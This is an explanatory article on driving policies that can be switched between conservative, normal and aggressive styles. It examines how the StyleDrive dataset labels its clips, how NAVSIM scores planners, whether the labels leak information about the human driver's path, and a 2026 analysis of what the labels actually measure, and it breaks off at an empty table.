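# Driving policies with selectable styles, from chill to assertive

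## How a driving policy learns to follow a style setting

A driving policy is the learned function that turns what a car senses into a planned path, or directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. Most driving policies have a single manner of driving. A style-conditioned policy takes an extra input, such as the label "aggressive" or a number on a scale, so that the same neural network can drive in different styles. For example, when turning across oncoming traffic, the car waits for a gap on one setting and turns before the traffic arrives on another. Several research groups have published such systems and explained where their labels come from. Tesla sells selectable driving styles to the public, with speed profiles that run from Sloth to Mad Max, but has not published comparable detail about how it trains them.

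### Imitation from many drivers

Most of these systems start from imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, in this case recorded stretches of driving. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, splits each recording into pairs of what the car sensed and what the driver did next. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a given sensor input is close to what the driver did. Nobody has to write rules for giving way, and *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that the training data could in theory come from large fleets of human-driven cars.

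A well-known weakness of this method is that the network trains only on situations that human drivers got into. On the road, its small errors carry the car into slightly different situations, where it makes larger errors. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how these errors can grow until the policy cannot recover.

A fleet brings a second difficulty because its drivers drive differently. *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (2017) treats style as a hidden factor, such as attentiveness or appetite for risk, that changes what a driver does. Recordings of the same task therefore fall into several clusters, or modes. If nothing in the network's input separates the modes, the result depends on how the network produces its output.

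Suppose 20% of drivers at a junction go and 80% wait. Two seconds later, those who went are travelling at 8 metres per second and those who waited are standing still. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that behaviour cloning commonly minimises squared error and yields one point estimate of the action. The estimate that minimises squared error over a mixed group is the group's average, here 1.6 metres per second, so the car would creep into the junction, which none of the drivers did. Training on absolute error favours the median instead, so the car would always wait. A network that samples from a learned distribution would go on roughly one approach in five, but neither the designer nor the passenger could choose which one.

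Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Crisp-Drive* that most end-to-end driving policies, which map sensor data straight to driving, learn the average style of their demonstrations. It is less clear how often this matters. In *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 "drivers", most of them planning programs rather than people, on the same recorded scenes. Among scenes with enough drivers to compare, the paths split into two groups sideways in about 7.4% and lengthwise in about 13.9%. A network that could output only one path returned something between the groups. Averaging is therefore a problem in the minority of scenes where a driver has a real choice, which are the scenes a style setting exists to control.

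In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and asked them to vary their style on purpose. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, a driver might go without slowing or wait until the other cars had passed. Plain behaviour cloning on these recordings, which had no input for style, safely covered an average of 51.0% of the route over 20 random scenarios. Adding a style value raised this to 62.1%. Adding a learned code for unexplained variation instead raised it to 83.4%, and adding both raised it to 92.1%. The spread between scenarios was 15 to 25 points, so these results are only weak evidence for the exact ordering. Still, style seems to be only part of what varies between demonstrations, and perhaps the smaller part.

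### Where the label enters the network

To train a policy to follow a style setting, developers attach a conditioning label to every demonstration and feed that label to the network along with the sensor data. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) labels driving clips as aggressive, normal or conservative, and it uses the simplest format, a one-hot vector. The vector has three slots, with a 1 in the slot for the clip's label and a 0 in the other two.

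They added this vector to four existing planners. AD-MLP, a small network that uses no cameras, takes the vector as input alongside the car's own motion data. In TransFuser, which combines camera images with laser scans, the vector is joined to the internal features from which the network computes its path, and a small extra layer shrinks the result back to the features' original length. DiffusionDrive and WoTE receive the vector in much the same way, in the parts that produce or adjust the path. The three planners that use sensors therefore receive the vector after perception, so at run time it can change how the car responds to a pedestrian but doesn't affect whether the network detects one.

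The common alternative is a learned embedding, a list of numbers for each label that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. This differs little from a one-hot vector, because multiplying a one-hot vector by a layer's weights picks out one column of them. Han and colleagues use an embedding for their conservative, moderate and aggressive modes and hold it fixed for a whole drive, although they train by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) rather than imitation. A policy can also take several labels at once. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) gives a robot one embedding for speed and another for how high it lifts an object, and joins both to the encoded observation.

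Other designs replace the categories with a number. Liu and colleagues compute a style value between −1 and 1. A scoring rule first ranks pairs of recorded actions by aggressiveness, using speed, throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, closeness to it and deviation from the lane line. The network then learns a value that agrees with those rankings. Zheng and colleagues instead adjust the network's internal representation. They adapt it to imitate one of six existing planners, record how the representation shifts, and add back a chosen fraction of that shift. A fraction of 0 gives the base policy and 1 gives the full style, and changing the fraction requires no retraining.

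A policy can learn styles without anyone naming them first. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026), which trains simulated background traffic, uses an encoder to sort each vehicle's recent motion into one of three clusters. Someone would have to work out what each cluster represents before offering it to a user.

Setting the style at run time is simple in all these designs. A person supplies the label as a request, whereas in training it came with the recording and described what the driver had done. Liu and colleagues provide a slider for this. Hao and colleagues ran one trained model through every test scene three times, with the vector held at aggressive, then normal, then conservative. In *π0.7*, a model for household robots, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) also drop labels at random during training, so that the policy still works when the user leaves some out.

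### How the label changes the odds

Nothing in this procedure gives the network a definition of assertive driving. It learns which paths tend to carry which label. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

p(path | scene, label) = p(path | scene) × p(label | scene, path) / p(label | scene)

The first term on the right is the share of drivers who take a given path in a given scene. The second is how often the labeller attaches the label to that path, and the divisor is how often the labeller attaches it across all the paths drivers take in that scene. Choosing a label therefore re-weights the demonstrations by the labeller's judgement. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same formula for policies conditioned on a total reward, and note that such a policy "re-weights the behavior"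 in the data. The formula holds for any kind of label, but it describes an ideal learner with unlimited data.

Return to the junction, and suppose the labeller marks 90% of the drivers who go as aggressive, and 10% of those who wait.

| Action | Share of drivers | Marked "aggressive" | Product | Share after choosing "aggressive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 69% |
| Wait | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | 31% |

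The two products add up to 0.26, so the chance of going rises from 20% to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The car still waits on nearly a third of its approaches, a rate that no designer chose. It results from the labeller marking a tenth of the drivers who waited, and from waiting being four times as common as going. In the demonstrations without the mark, the driver goes in only 0.02/0.74, or about 3%, of cases.

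Suppose a different labeller looks only at the scene and marks 60% of all clips from busy junctions as aggressive, regardless of what the driver did. The second term and the divisor are then both 0.6, so they cancel and the chance of going stays at 20%. The switch has no effect, even though the data contain many labels and the network has learned them perfectly.

This is confounding, because the label tracks something other than its target. A subtler case arises when the network cannot sense what the label tracks. If a labeller marked every sports car as aggressive, the setting would shift the driving towards the way people drive sports cars, even if the software were running in a van.

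The formula also limits what a setting can do. A path that no demonstrator took has a probability of zero, and re-weighting leaves it at zero. Real networks do generalise beyond this, and Zheng and colleagues blended styles to obtain driving that matched none of their six planners, but such behaviour was not demonstrated. Rare labels are also a problem. In the analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the bound on the learner's error is inversely proportional to the share of data that carries the requested value. If 26% of the clips at dry junctions are aggressive but only 1% of those in snow are, the bound is 26 times looser in snow, other things being equal, although the user's switch looks the same in both conditions.

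### Style labels and quality labels

A quality label grades a demonstration by the driver's skill or by the outcome. It enters the network in the same way as a style label and obeys the same formula, but it rests on the assumption that only one setting is sensible, whereas reasonable people can prefer different styles. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, give each demonstrator an expertise level, defined as the probability that a recorded action came from the optimal policy. This definition requires a single optimal policy. Ai and colleagues grade robot recordings from 1 to 5, add labels for speed and mistakes, and at run time ask for high quality and no mistakes.

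Driving data make style and skill easy to confuse. A labeller who marks hard braking as aggressive may be marking drivers who failed to look ahead, and a user who asks for assertive driving would then get those drivers' clumsiness too. A score meant to measure skill can also favour a style. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Likelihood to Utility* that human demonstrations are not necessarily optimal, and train their planner on a measured score instead. They scored 262,144 candidate paths in each of 103,288 scenes, about 27 billion scores, and taught the network to adjust a path to raise its score. The score includes progress along the route, so it is not neutral between patient and pushy driving.

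### Measures of driving, and the NAVSIM benchmark

Comparing driving styles requires physical measures. Headway is the time, in seconds, that a car needs to reach the present position of the car ahead. A car travelling 30 metres behind another at 20 metres per second has a headway of 1.5 seconds. Time-to-collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed, the two never collide. If it slows to 15 metres per second, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and time-to-collision is 6 seconds. A tailgater can therefore have a very short headway but no impending collision until the car in front brakes. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as roughness.

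Much of the research tests its planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded real-world scenes. As *NAVSIM* (2024) sets out, the planner receives the sensor data once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. They do not react to the car. The overall score, PDMS, is calculated for each scene and then averaged:

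PDMS = no collision × on the road × (5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Leaving the road or causing a collision with another road user makes the whole score zero, while hitting a static object halves it. The time-to-collision part is 0 if the time to collision falls below a threshold and 1 otherwise. Progress compares the distance covered with the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover, and comfort checks acceleration and jerk against fixed limits. A path with no violations and 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 0.92. A path with full progress that breaks only the time-to-collision limit scores 7/12, or about 0.58. Hao and colleagues adapt the score to the requested style, for example by loosening the comfort limits by 20% for aggressive driving and tightening them by 20% for conservative driving.

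On a scale of 0 to 100, the recorded human drivers score 94.8, and almost all of the points they lose are for progress. Recent planners score about as well, with Yang and colleagues reporting 94.5 and Zheng and colleagues reaching 95.4 with their best blend of styles. That blend made more progress than the humans (91.8 against 87.5) but did slightly worse on collisions and on staying on the road. The human score is slightly inflated because the benchmark leaves out scenes in which the human path scored below 80. Even so, a planner can outscore the humans by making more progress. When Zheng and colleagues turned their most assertive single style up to full strength, the score rose from 91.2 to 94.1, while their smoothest style lowered it to 90.3.

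The fixed traffic is the more serious limitation for judging an assertive setting. If the tested car cuts in, the driver behind never brakes, so the score doesn't include any discomfort or danger to that driver. NAVSIM also doesn't count it as the tested car's fault if it is hit from behind. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of eight planners with their results in a simulator where traffic does react. The two rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress part alone and only 0.45 for the collision part. Eight planners is a small sample, and their collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little difference to rank. PDMS seems to be a fair guide to which planner drives best overall, but a poor guide to how a bolder setting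 affects other drivers.

### Supervised driver assistance

Commercial style settings such as Tesla's profiles are mostly found in supervised driver assistance (Level 2). The system steers, accelerates and brakes, while a human must watch the road and remains responsible. Liu and colleagues observe that the technology's current limits require drivers to stay vigilant and ready to take control at any time. In a driverless car, nobody on board has that duty, and the system must handle its own failures.

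A style setting means something different in a supervised car than in a driverless one. Under supervision, the person who chooses the assertive mode is also the safety backup, and that choice can leave them less time to intervene. If headway falls from two seconds to one, so does the time they have to notice that the system has not braked. The setting's effect may also be hard to predict. Liu and colleagues found that the same slider value could produce full acceleration from a standing start and a slow turn at a junction. A passenger in a driverless car chooses the style without any duty to watch the road. In both cases, the choice also affects people who did not make it, such as a cyclist alongside or the driver behind.

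Whether it is safe to offer such a switch therefore depends on whether the label encodes the driver's style or instead the road, the vehicle, the driver's skill or the labeller's habits. It also depends on who bears the risk of the choice.

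## StyleDrive: labelling driving clips as aggressive, normal or conservative

The three-slot style vector described above takes its labels from StyleDrive, a dataset of nearly 30,000 short driving scenes. Hao and colleagues drew the scenes from OpenScene, a redistribution of an older collection called nuPlan (*BLUE*, 2026). According to the 2026 version of their paper, more than 16 drivers recorded OpenScene in Singapore and the United States.

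The data fields listed on the StyleDrive project page cover speed, acceleration, heading and gaps to other vehicles, but do not identify the driver. Nobody can therefore use them to check whether one person's clips tend to get the same label, as they should if the label captured a lasting habit. The labels describe how someone drove for a few seconds. Hao's group calls them "preferences", but a passenger might prefer a different style.

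### From a recording to a label

Hao and colleagues begin labelling by using the map to sort each clip into one of 11 scene types, such as lane following, lane changes, crosswalks and unprotected intersections (junctions without traffic lights or stop signs). To make this possible, they edited nuPlan's maps by hand, marking merging zones, roundabouts, the narrow rural roads around Pittsburgh, and the internal roads of hotels, casinos, hospitals and airports.

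A map doesn't show traffic, so the next step uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in video and text and outputs text. The group fine-tuned an existing model, Video-LLaMA3, on about 268,000 question-and-answer examples about road scenes. They then asked it fixed questions for each scene type, such as whether there is a car ahead in the same lane or whether pedestrians are near the crossing, and tagged each clip with the answers.

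Written rules combine these tags with the recorded motion. Lane following has six cases, because the vehicle ahead can be close, far or absent and the road can be straight or curved. The rules for each case use speed, acceleration and, if there is a vehicle ahead, the share of time the gap was unsafe. Extreme values make the clip aggressive. Low speed, steady acceleration or consistently large gaps make it conservative, and anything else is normal. The thresholds come from the spread of driving in each kind of scene, with some adjustment by experts. "Aggressive" therefore means fast or abrupt compared with OpenScene's drivers, and a different group of drivers would change the thresholds.

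Some rules account for the risk to other people. When a driver changes lanes in front of another vehicle, the clip counts as aggressive at any speed if it shows high peak acceleration, uneven acceleration or a sharp change of heading. If there is no vehicle behind, it counts as aggressive only if the car is also travelling fast.

The crosswalk rule is cruder. It labels a clip aggressive if the car's average speed, peak acceleration or variation in acceleration is above a threshold, or if the car is speeding up. But a very low average speed (the paper's example is below 2 metres per second) makes the clip conservative regardless of the other measures. Suppose a driver waits at a crossing for three seconds, then accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for one second while a pedestrian is still on the road. The average speed over those four seconds is about 0.4 metres per second, so the rule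 labels the clip conservative. It also gives that label to a driver stuck in a queue, who can't choose how fast to go.

The vision-language model then classifies the driving. Its prompt contains the video, the scene description and the measured motion, along with questions such as whether the driver appears cautious given the pedestrians. This step aims to capture intent that fixed rules miss. However, the two classifications are not independent, because the rules rely on the model's tags and both methods use the same kinds of motion measurement. If the model misses a pedestrian, that can distort both classifications.

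### Combining the two classifications

When Hao and colleagues inspected the two sets of classifications by hand, they found that both usually caught aggressive driving, and that each caught real cases that the other missed. The model often confused conservative with normal driving, especially at low speed. They therefore chose an uneven rule:

- A clip is aggressive if either the rules or the model classify it as aggressive.
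- It is conservative only if both classify it as conservative.
- Every other clip is normal.

People then review some of the edge cases.

The "either" condition produces more false alarms than the rules or the model would alone. Suppose each wrongly flags 5% of the clips that are not aggressive, and their mistakes are independent. Both get such a clip right 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the combined false-alarm rate is 9.75%. Requiring them to agree would lower the rate to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, as seems likely given their shared inputs, the "either" rate falls between 5% and 9.75%.

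A rate of that size matters because truly aggressive driving is probably uncommon. If 5% of clips were aggressive and both sources caught all of them, the combined rule would mark about 14.3% of clips as aggressive, and roughly two-thirds of those marks would be wrong. These error rates are invented, and human review would remove some of the mistakes. But StyleDrive labels 14.6% of its clips aggressive, so the share alone doesn't rule out the possibility that most of those clips show ordinary driving.

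Hao's group presents the rule as a way to avoid overlooking high-risk situations. That would make sense for a tool that flags dangerous drivers, where someone can check a false alarm. When the labels are used to condition a driving policy, however, a false alarm becomes a training example. Ordinary clips in the aggressive class make the aggressive setting more like ordinary driving, while the strict condition on the conservative class should keep that class small and more distinct.

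### Where the aggressive clips come from

Overall, Hao and colleagues label 79.8% of clips normal, 14.6% aggressive and 5.5% conservative. The proportions vary a good deal between scene types:

| Scene type | Share of all clips | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 52.2% | 10.8% | 4.1% |
| Special interior roads | 14.9% | 37.3% | 3.9% |
| Crosswalks | 5.9% | 14.7% | 5.0% |
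| Unprotected intersections | 4.6% | 12.2% | 2.0% |
| On a main road, with side traffic merging | 2.8% | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 2.5% | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Lane changes | 1.2% | 32.4% | 12.7% |

Uneven label shares are acceptable as long as the labels still separate different ways of driving within each scene. The divisor in the previous section's formula then cancels out differences in how common a label is from scene to scene. Zheng and colleagues later found that the labels mostly track speed and scene, which casts doubt on whether they distinguish ways of driving within a scene.

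The table also shows which situations a network learns "aggressive" driving from. Lane following and interior roads each supply aggressive clips equal to about 5.6% of the dataset. More than a third of the aggressive examples come from interior roads, which are those inside places like hotels and airports. Lane changes give a network very little to learn from, although a passenger would quickly notice an assertive setting there. They make up only about 360 clips, of which fewer than 120 are aggressive and fewer than 50 are conservative.

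Finer categories would leave even fewer clips in each one. Hao and colleagues report that using more than three levels often produced ambiguous or overlapping labels.

### A score with different limits for each style

To judge whether a planner follows the labels, Hao and colleagues changed the definitions of time-to-collision, comfort and progress in PDMS, the overall NAVSIM score. They kept the usual definitions for collisions and staying on the road.

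The minimum allowed time-to-collision is 0.8 seconds for a clip labelled aggressive, 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative. If the car is closing on a slower vehicle at 10 metres per second, these limits correspond to gaps of 8, 10 and 12 metres. A path that closes the gap to 9 metres passes only if the clip is labelled aggressive, and a path that fails loses five-twelfths of the maximum score for the scene. Because the limit varies by style, equal scores for two styles do not imply equal safety.

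*iPad* (2025), which describes another planner trained on the NAVSIM measures, gives the standard comfort limit on jerk as 8.37 metres per second cubed. The 20% adjustments mentioned earlier would make the limit about 10.0 for aggressive driving and 6.7 for conservative driving. Comfort hardly affects the results, because every planner tested scored above 99 out of 100 for it.

The new progress measure is the hardest to interpret. It compares the planner's distance with the distance that the human covered in the same four seconds, where ordinary PDMS uses a rule-based planner:

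progress = max(1 − 1.2 × ((planner's distance − human's distance) / tolerance)², 0)

The tolerance is 3 metres when the human covered less than 10 metres, and it rises to 7 metres when the human covered 40 or more. If the human covered 30 metres, the tolerance is 6. A planner that covers 33 metres then scores 1 − 1.2 × (3/6)² = 0.70, and so does one that covers 27, because squaring removes the sign of the difference. The score measures how closely a planner matches the human's distance, so it can't be used to tell whether the aggressive setting takes the car further than the normal one.

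Hao's group supports the new score by showing that it separates planners more than PDMS does. Across three planners that take a style label, the gap between the highest and lowest progress scores grew from 3.28 points to 7.57. But these planners are different networks, each given the labels attached to the clips, so the wider gap shows that the score is more sensitive to the choice of planner, not to the choice of style.

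### Results with and without the label

Adding the style label raised the score for three of the four planners that Hao and colleagues tested. TransFuser went from 78.12 to 81.09, WoTE from 79.56 to 81.38, and DiffusionDrive from 79.33 to 84.10. AD-MLP fell from 63.72 to 60.02, and the paper's explanation is that a planner cannot use a style if it cannot perceive the scene.

The label also brought the planned paths closer to the human ones. DiffusionDrive's error, averaged over points two, three and four seconds ahead, fell by 14%, from 1.167 metres to 1.001. The other three models' errors fell by between 2% and 6%.

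In these runs, each test clip came with its own label. In the forced-label runs mentioned earlier, the same trained DiffusionDrive model kept one label throughout, much as it would if a user picked a setting and left it there:

| DiffusionDrive | No collision | On the road | Time-to-collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label input | 96.66 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 80.39 | 79.33 |
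| Each clip's own label | 97.81 | 93.45 | 92.81 | 84.84 | 84.10 |
| Always aggressive | 97.38 | 93.20 | 92.01 | 84.01 | 83.04 |
| Always normal | 97.66 | 93.32 | 92.16 | 84.21 | 83.52 |
| Always conservative | 98.23 | 93.59 | 94.98 | 81.36 | 83.90 |

The style setting clearly affects safety, as all three safety measures improve from aggressive to normal to conservative. The no-collision column is the easiest to compare because its definition is the same for every style. The aggressive setting loses 2.62 points in that column, nearly 50% more than the 1.77 lost by the conservative setting.

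Most of the difference lies between conservative and the other two settings. On time-to-collision, aggressive and normal are 0.15 points apart, while conservative is almost 3 points better than either. The fusion rule could produce this pattern if it labels a lot of ordinary driving as aggressive but applies the conservative label strictly. The drivers in OpenScene may also have rarely done anything very aggressive. With one result per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, small gaps such as the one between 97.38 and 97.66 are weak evidence on their own.

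The progress column measures closeness to the human, so it is a poor guide to assertiveness. Always-aggressive scores 84.01 and always-normal scores 84.21. The aggressive setting could have gone further than the human in many scenes or stopped short in others, and the average would look the same. Hao and colleagues attribute the peak at normal to how common normal clips are.

*PersonaDrive* (2026) measures the effect of style more directly. Its driving agents search a separate database of examples for each style and drive whole routes in simulation. From the conservative to the aggressive style, average speed rose by 19.8% and acceleration by 24.9%, while comfort fell by 15.7%. On one route, the aggressive agent overtook a cyclist at once, while the conservative agent waited behind. These figures don't show how large the effect is in StyleDrive, which is a different system, but the same measurements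 would be easy to make there.

In the table, the model with a label input has fewer collisions and stays on the road more often than the model without one, even when the label is set to aggressive. This is odd if the label conveys only style, because a request for aggressive driving shouldn't make a car safer. Either training with the label improved the planner in general, or the two training runs happened to turn out differently.

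### Does the label give away the answer?

Hao and colleagues take the gains as strong evidence that their labels are valid, and as further support they note that using each clip's own label works better than forcing the same label on every clip. The gains could also come from leakage, which occurs when a label contains information about the correct answer that would not be available in real use. StyleDrive's rules compute the labels from the human's recorded motion, and the benchmark then compares the planner's path with that same human's path. A label supplied at test time may therefore hint at what the human was about to do. This is an inference from the labelling procedure, not a published finding.

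Whether the label gives away the future depends on which frames it was based on. A NAVSIM planner receives four past frames covering two seconds before it plans its four-second path, according to *D3-MoE* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If the label used only those two seconds, it would reveal nothing about the future. But the StyleDrive project page lists average speed over the "last 10 frames", which would cover about five seconds at the same frame rate. It doesn't state where those frames fall relative to the moment of prediction. In its example videos, drivers start in similar positions and are told apart by how far they have got seven seconds later, which suggests that the labels draw on what happened next.

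Two equally patient drivers waiting to turn at a junction can behave differently because of the traffic. One finds a gap and accelerates briskly through it, while the other faces a steady stream of cars and stays put. If the rules mark the driver who went as aggressive, the label can indicate to a planner that a gap opened up, and the planner's path will be closer to the human's. That improvement would come from information about how the traffic developed, not from the driver's temperament. When a user selects "aggressive" on a real journey, the setting doesn't tell the car how the traffic will develop.

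In the forced-label test, every scene gets the same label, so the label reveals nothing about a particular scene. Yet the three constant settings keep between 78% and 96% of DiffusionDrive's 4.77-point gain. Part of the conservative setting's total may come from the scoring method, which penalizes excessive caution only through the progress measure. Always-normal is the fairest comparison because normal is by far the most common label, and it keeps 88% of the gain. Leakage at test time therefore seems to account for only a small part of the higher score. The rest must come from training, perhaps because the label lets the network separate styles that it would otherwise average, or because of the extra layers that process the label.

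The path error is much more vulnerable to leakage. It measures distance from the human's actual path, so a hint about the human's next move would reduce it. Hao and colleagues do not report path errors for forced labels, so the fall from 1.167 to 1.001 metres could be mostly style or mostly leakage.

Researchers could separate the two by recomputing each label using only the driving before the planner starts to predict, retraining the planner, and checking whether the path error still improves. If it does, the label contains information about the driver that persists over time. If the improvement disappears, it probably came from the future part of the clip. Taking the label from other clips by the same driver would be a stricter test, but it requires driver identities, which StyleDrive lacks. Training the same network on labels shuffled among clips of the same scene type would show how much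 the extra layers contribute by themselves.

A separate test, which leakage cannot affect because it doesn't use the human's path, can check whether the switch changes the driving as intended. *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency* (2019) proposes running the labelling program on the behaviour that a policy generates and checking whether it returns the label that the user requested. For StyleDrive, this would mean generating an aggressive, a normal and a conservative path in every test scene, applying the written rules to all three, and recording speed, distance and the smallest gap. The labels and trained models can be downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, so outsiders could run the test.

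Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by generating the styled paths themselves. For every NAVSIM scene, they keep the human's path as the normal one and create two more. For the aggressive path, they raise the human's speed by 5% to 25%, subject to the speed limit and the curve of the road. For the conservative path, they slow the car and widen the gap ahead, and they brake harder or cut the path short if that isn't enough. Every scene therefore has one path of each style, and because the style is chosen before the path is generated, the label can't be used to infer which way the human went. The drawback is that the designers' formula defines "aggressive", so a network trained this way can learn to drive faster along the human's route but not when assertive drivers take a gap that others would leave.

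## A 2026 test of what the StyleDrive labels measure

StyleDrive doesn't identify its drivers, so nobody can test its labels by checking whether one person's clips get the same label. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues instead grouped the human paths in NAVSIM's test scenes by StyleDrive label and measured how much the groups differed in acceleration, braking, jerk and distance from other road users. The groups barely differed on most of these measures, although they should have differed clearly, because Hao and colleagues had computed the labels largely from the car's own motion.

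### Effect size and added variance

An effect size here is roughly the share of the variation in a quantity that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if aggressive, normal and conservative clips all have the same average peak acceleration, and 1 if the label determines the peak acceleration. Real labels give values well below 1, especially when most clips carry the same label. If aggressive clips averaged one standard deviation above normal clips and conservative clips one below, and about 80% of clips were labelled normal, as in StyleDrive, the effect size would be only about 0.16.

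If drivers brake harder at junctions, a label that only marked junctions would also seem to mark hard braking. Zheng and colleagues therefore also calculated the label's added explained variance. They predicted each path's harshness first from the scene (its type, any turn, any vehicle ahead and the shape of the road), then from the scene and the label together. If the scene explained 30% of the variation, and the scene and label together explained 34%, the label would add 0.04.

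| Measured on the human paths | Effect size of the label |
|---|---|
| Peak acceleration | 0.006 |
| Peak braking | 0.012 |
| Jerk | 0.05 or less |
| Combined harshness score | 0.063 |
| Average speed | 0.088 |

A value of 0.006 corresponds to a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation between neighbouring labels, under the assumptions of the example above. Knowing that a clip is labelled "aggressive" barely helps predict how hard the driver accelerated.

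After accounting for the scene, the label added 0.037 for harshness and 0.000 for closeness to other road users. The small gain for harshness suggests that the labels contain a little information about how people drive within a scene, though some of that may be speed, which isn't among the listed scene features. The zero is more surprising, because the rules for lane following and intersections use the share of time that the gap ahead was unsafe. A passenger who chose "conservative" to get a longer gap would be relying on labels that add no measurable information about gaps once the scene is accounted for.

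Zheng and colleagues conclude that speed dominates the labels, which is true only relative to the other measures, since the effect size for average speed is just 0.088. When they ignored the labels and grouped the same paths by speed, the effect sizes for peak acceleration and braking rose to between 0.38 and 0.40, so speed indicates how hard someone accelerated much better than the style label does.

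The connection with speed is clearest in the conservative clips. Their median speed is 0.45 metres per second, at which a car covers less than 2 metres in NAVSIM's four seconds. In 77.5% of them the car is nearly stationary, moving at under 2 metres per second. This follows from the labelling rules, because in several scene types a low average speed is enough to make a clip conservative.

A driver waiting at a red light has little chance to show a style. *StyleVLA* (2026) reports the same problem with generated data. A motion planner drove each scenario in five styles, but dense traffic could make the "sporty" and "comfort" versions identical. *StyleVLA* removed examples in which the motion didn't clearly match the style. *DriveDNA* (2026) reduces the problem by comparing each stretch of driving only with others in the same context, such as stop-and-go traffic.

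StyleDrive has about 1,650 conservative clips. If the proportion in the test scenes holds for the whole dataset, only about 370 of them show a car moving faster than 2 metres per second. A network would have few examples of cautious driving on an open road and many of "conservative" cars standing still. At run time, a car on the conservative setting might be slow to pull away from a stop, which is not what most people mean by caution. The label could also leak information during testing, since a "conservative" label on a stopped car suggests that the human driver was going to remain stopped.

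### Six planners in place of human drivers

Zheng and colleagues propose defining a style as the habits of one consistent driver across many scenes. Most of their 16 drivers are planning programs, which can run on identical scenes. The researchers count all the human recordings as a single driver. Driver identity had an effect size of 0.275 for peak acceleration, about 0.45 for jerk, and only 0.005 for average speed, which depends largely on the road and traffic. With the scene accounted for, identity added 0.232 for harshness, more than six times what the StyleDrive label added.

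The comparison favours the planners. Each scene has only one human path, so the label test compares people in different situations, while the planner test compares many paths through the same situation. Some planners are also far harsher than a typical human driver, which makes them easy to tell apart. The result shows that planners differ consistently, but it doesn't measure how much people differ.

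To turn these differences into an adjustable style, the group works through five steps:

1. They train a base planner on human paths. A vision-language model converts the camera images, the car's motion and the route instruction into an internal representation, and a decoder converts that into acceleration and turning.
2. For each of six existing planners, they train a small set of weight changes that makes the base planner imitate it. The original weights stay fixed.
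3. In a new scene, they compute the representation with and without those changes. The difference is the style direction for that scene.
4. They add a chosen fraction of the difference to the base representation.
5. The decoder generates 16 candidate paths from different random starting points, and a selector picks one.

The fourth step is a single formula:

representation used = base + α × (adapted − base)

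Here α is the chosen fraction, from 0 to 1. To mix styles, Zheng and colleagues take a weighted average of the weight changes from the second step, compute one combined direction, and scale it with α in the same way.

The method builds on work by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtracted a network's original weights from its weights after further training on a task, and called the difference a task vector. Adding the vector to the original weights strengthened the new behaviour, and subtracting it weakened it. For example, they trained a language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general form, in which each vector has its own multiplier. In the driving version,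 the mixing weights must add up to 1, so α alone controls the overall strength.

Neither kind of arithmetic guarantees that a halfway setting produces halfway driving, because the decoder's response to its input isn't linear. For example, averaging the separate harshness scores of DiffusionDriveV2 and GTRS would give 1.96, but their 60/40 mix scores 2.66, so the harsher planner has more influence than its share suggests.

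### Scores for harshness and proximity

Zheng and colleagues summarise each style with two scores. The harshness score combines peak acceleration, peak braking, and forward and sideways jerk. The proximity score combines headway, time-to-collision, the distance to the nearest object, and the distance to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. For each measure, they take the median across scenes and compare it with the human median:

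standardised difference = (driver's median − human median) / spread across drivers

The spread is the standard deviation across eight reference drivers: the human recordings, the base planner and the six planners it imitates. For peak acceleration, the human median is 0.24 metres per second squared and the spread is about 0.69. The full DiffusionDriveV2 style has a median of 2.66, so its standardised difference is about 3.5. Harshness is the average of four such differences. Proximity is calculated the same way with the sign reversed, so a positive score means smaller gaps than the human's.

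The two scales are not interchangeable. One unit of proximity corresponds to only about 0.2 seconds of headway because the eight reference drivers keep similar distances. Adding a very cautious planner to the reference group would change every score, even if all the driving stayed the same.

Before scoring a style, the group removes paths that fail the benchmark's safety and progress checks. This keeps crashes from distorting the description of a style, but it also removes the closest encounters. The proximity score therefore describes ordinary gaps on acceptable paths and doesn't measure how often a style gets dangerously close.

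### Turning up the style

Two of the six styles pull in opposite directions on harshness. DiffusionDriveV2 makes the base planner much harsher, while GTRS makes it smoother:

| α | DiffusionDriveV2: harshness | Headway | PDMS | GTRS: harshness | Headway | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
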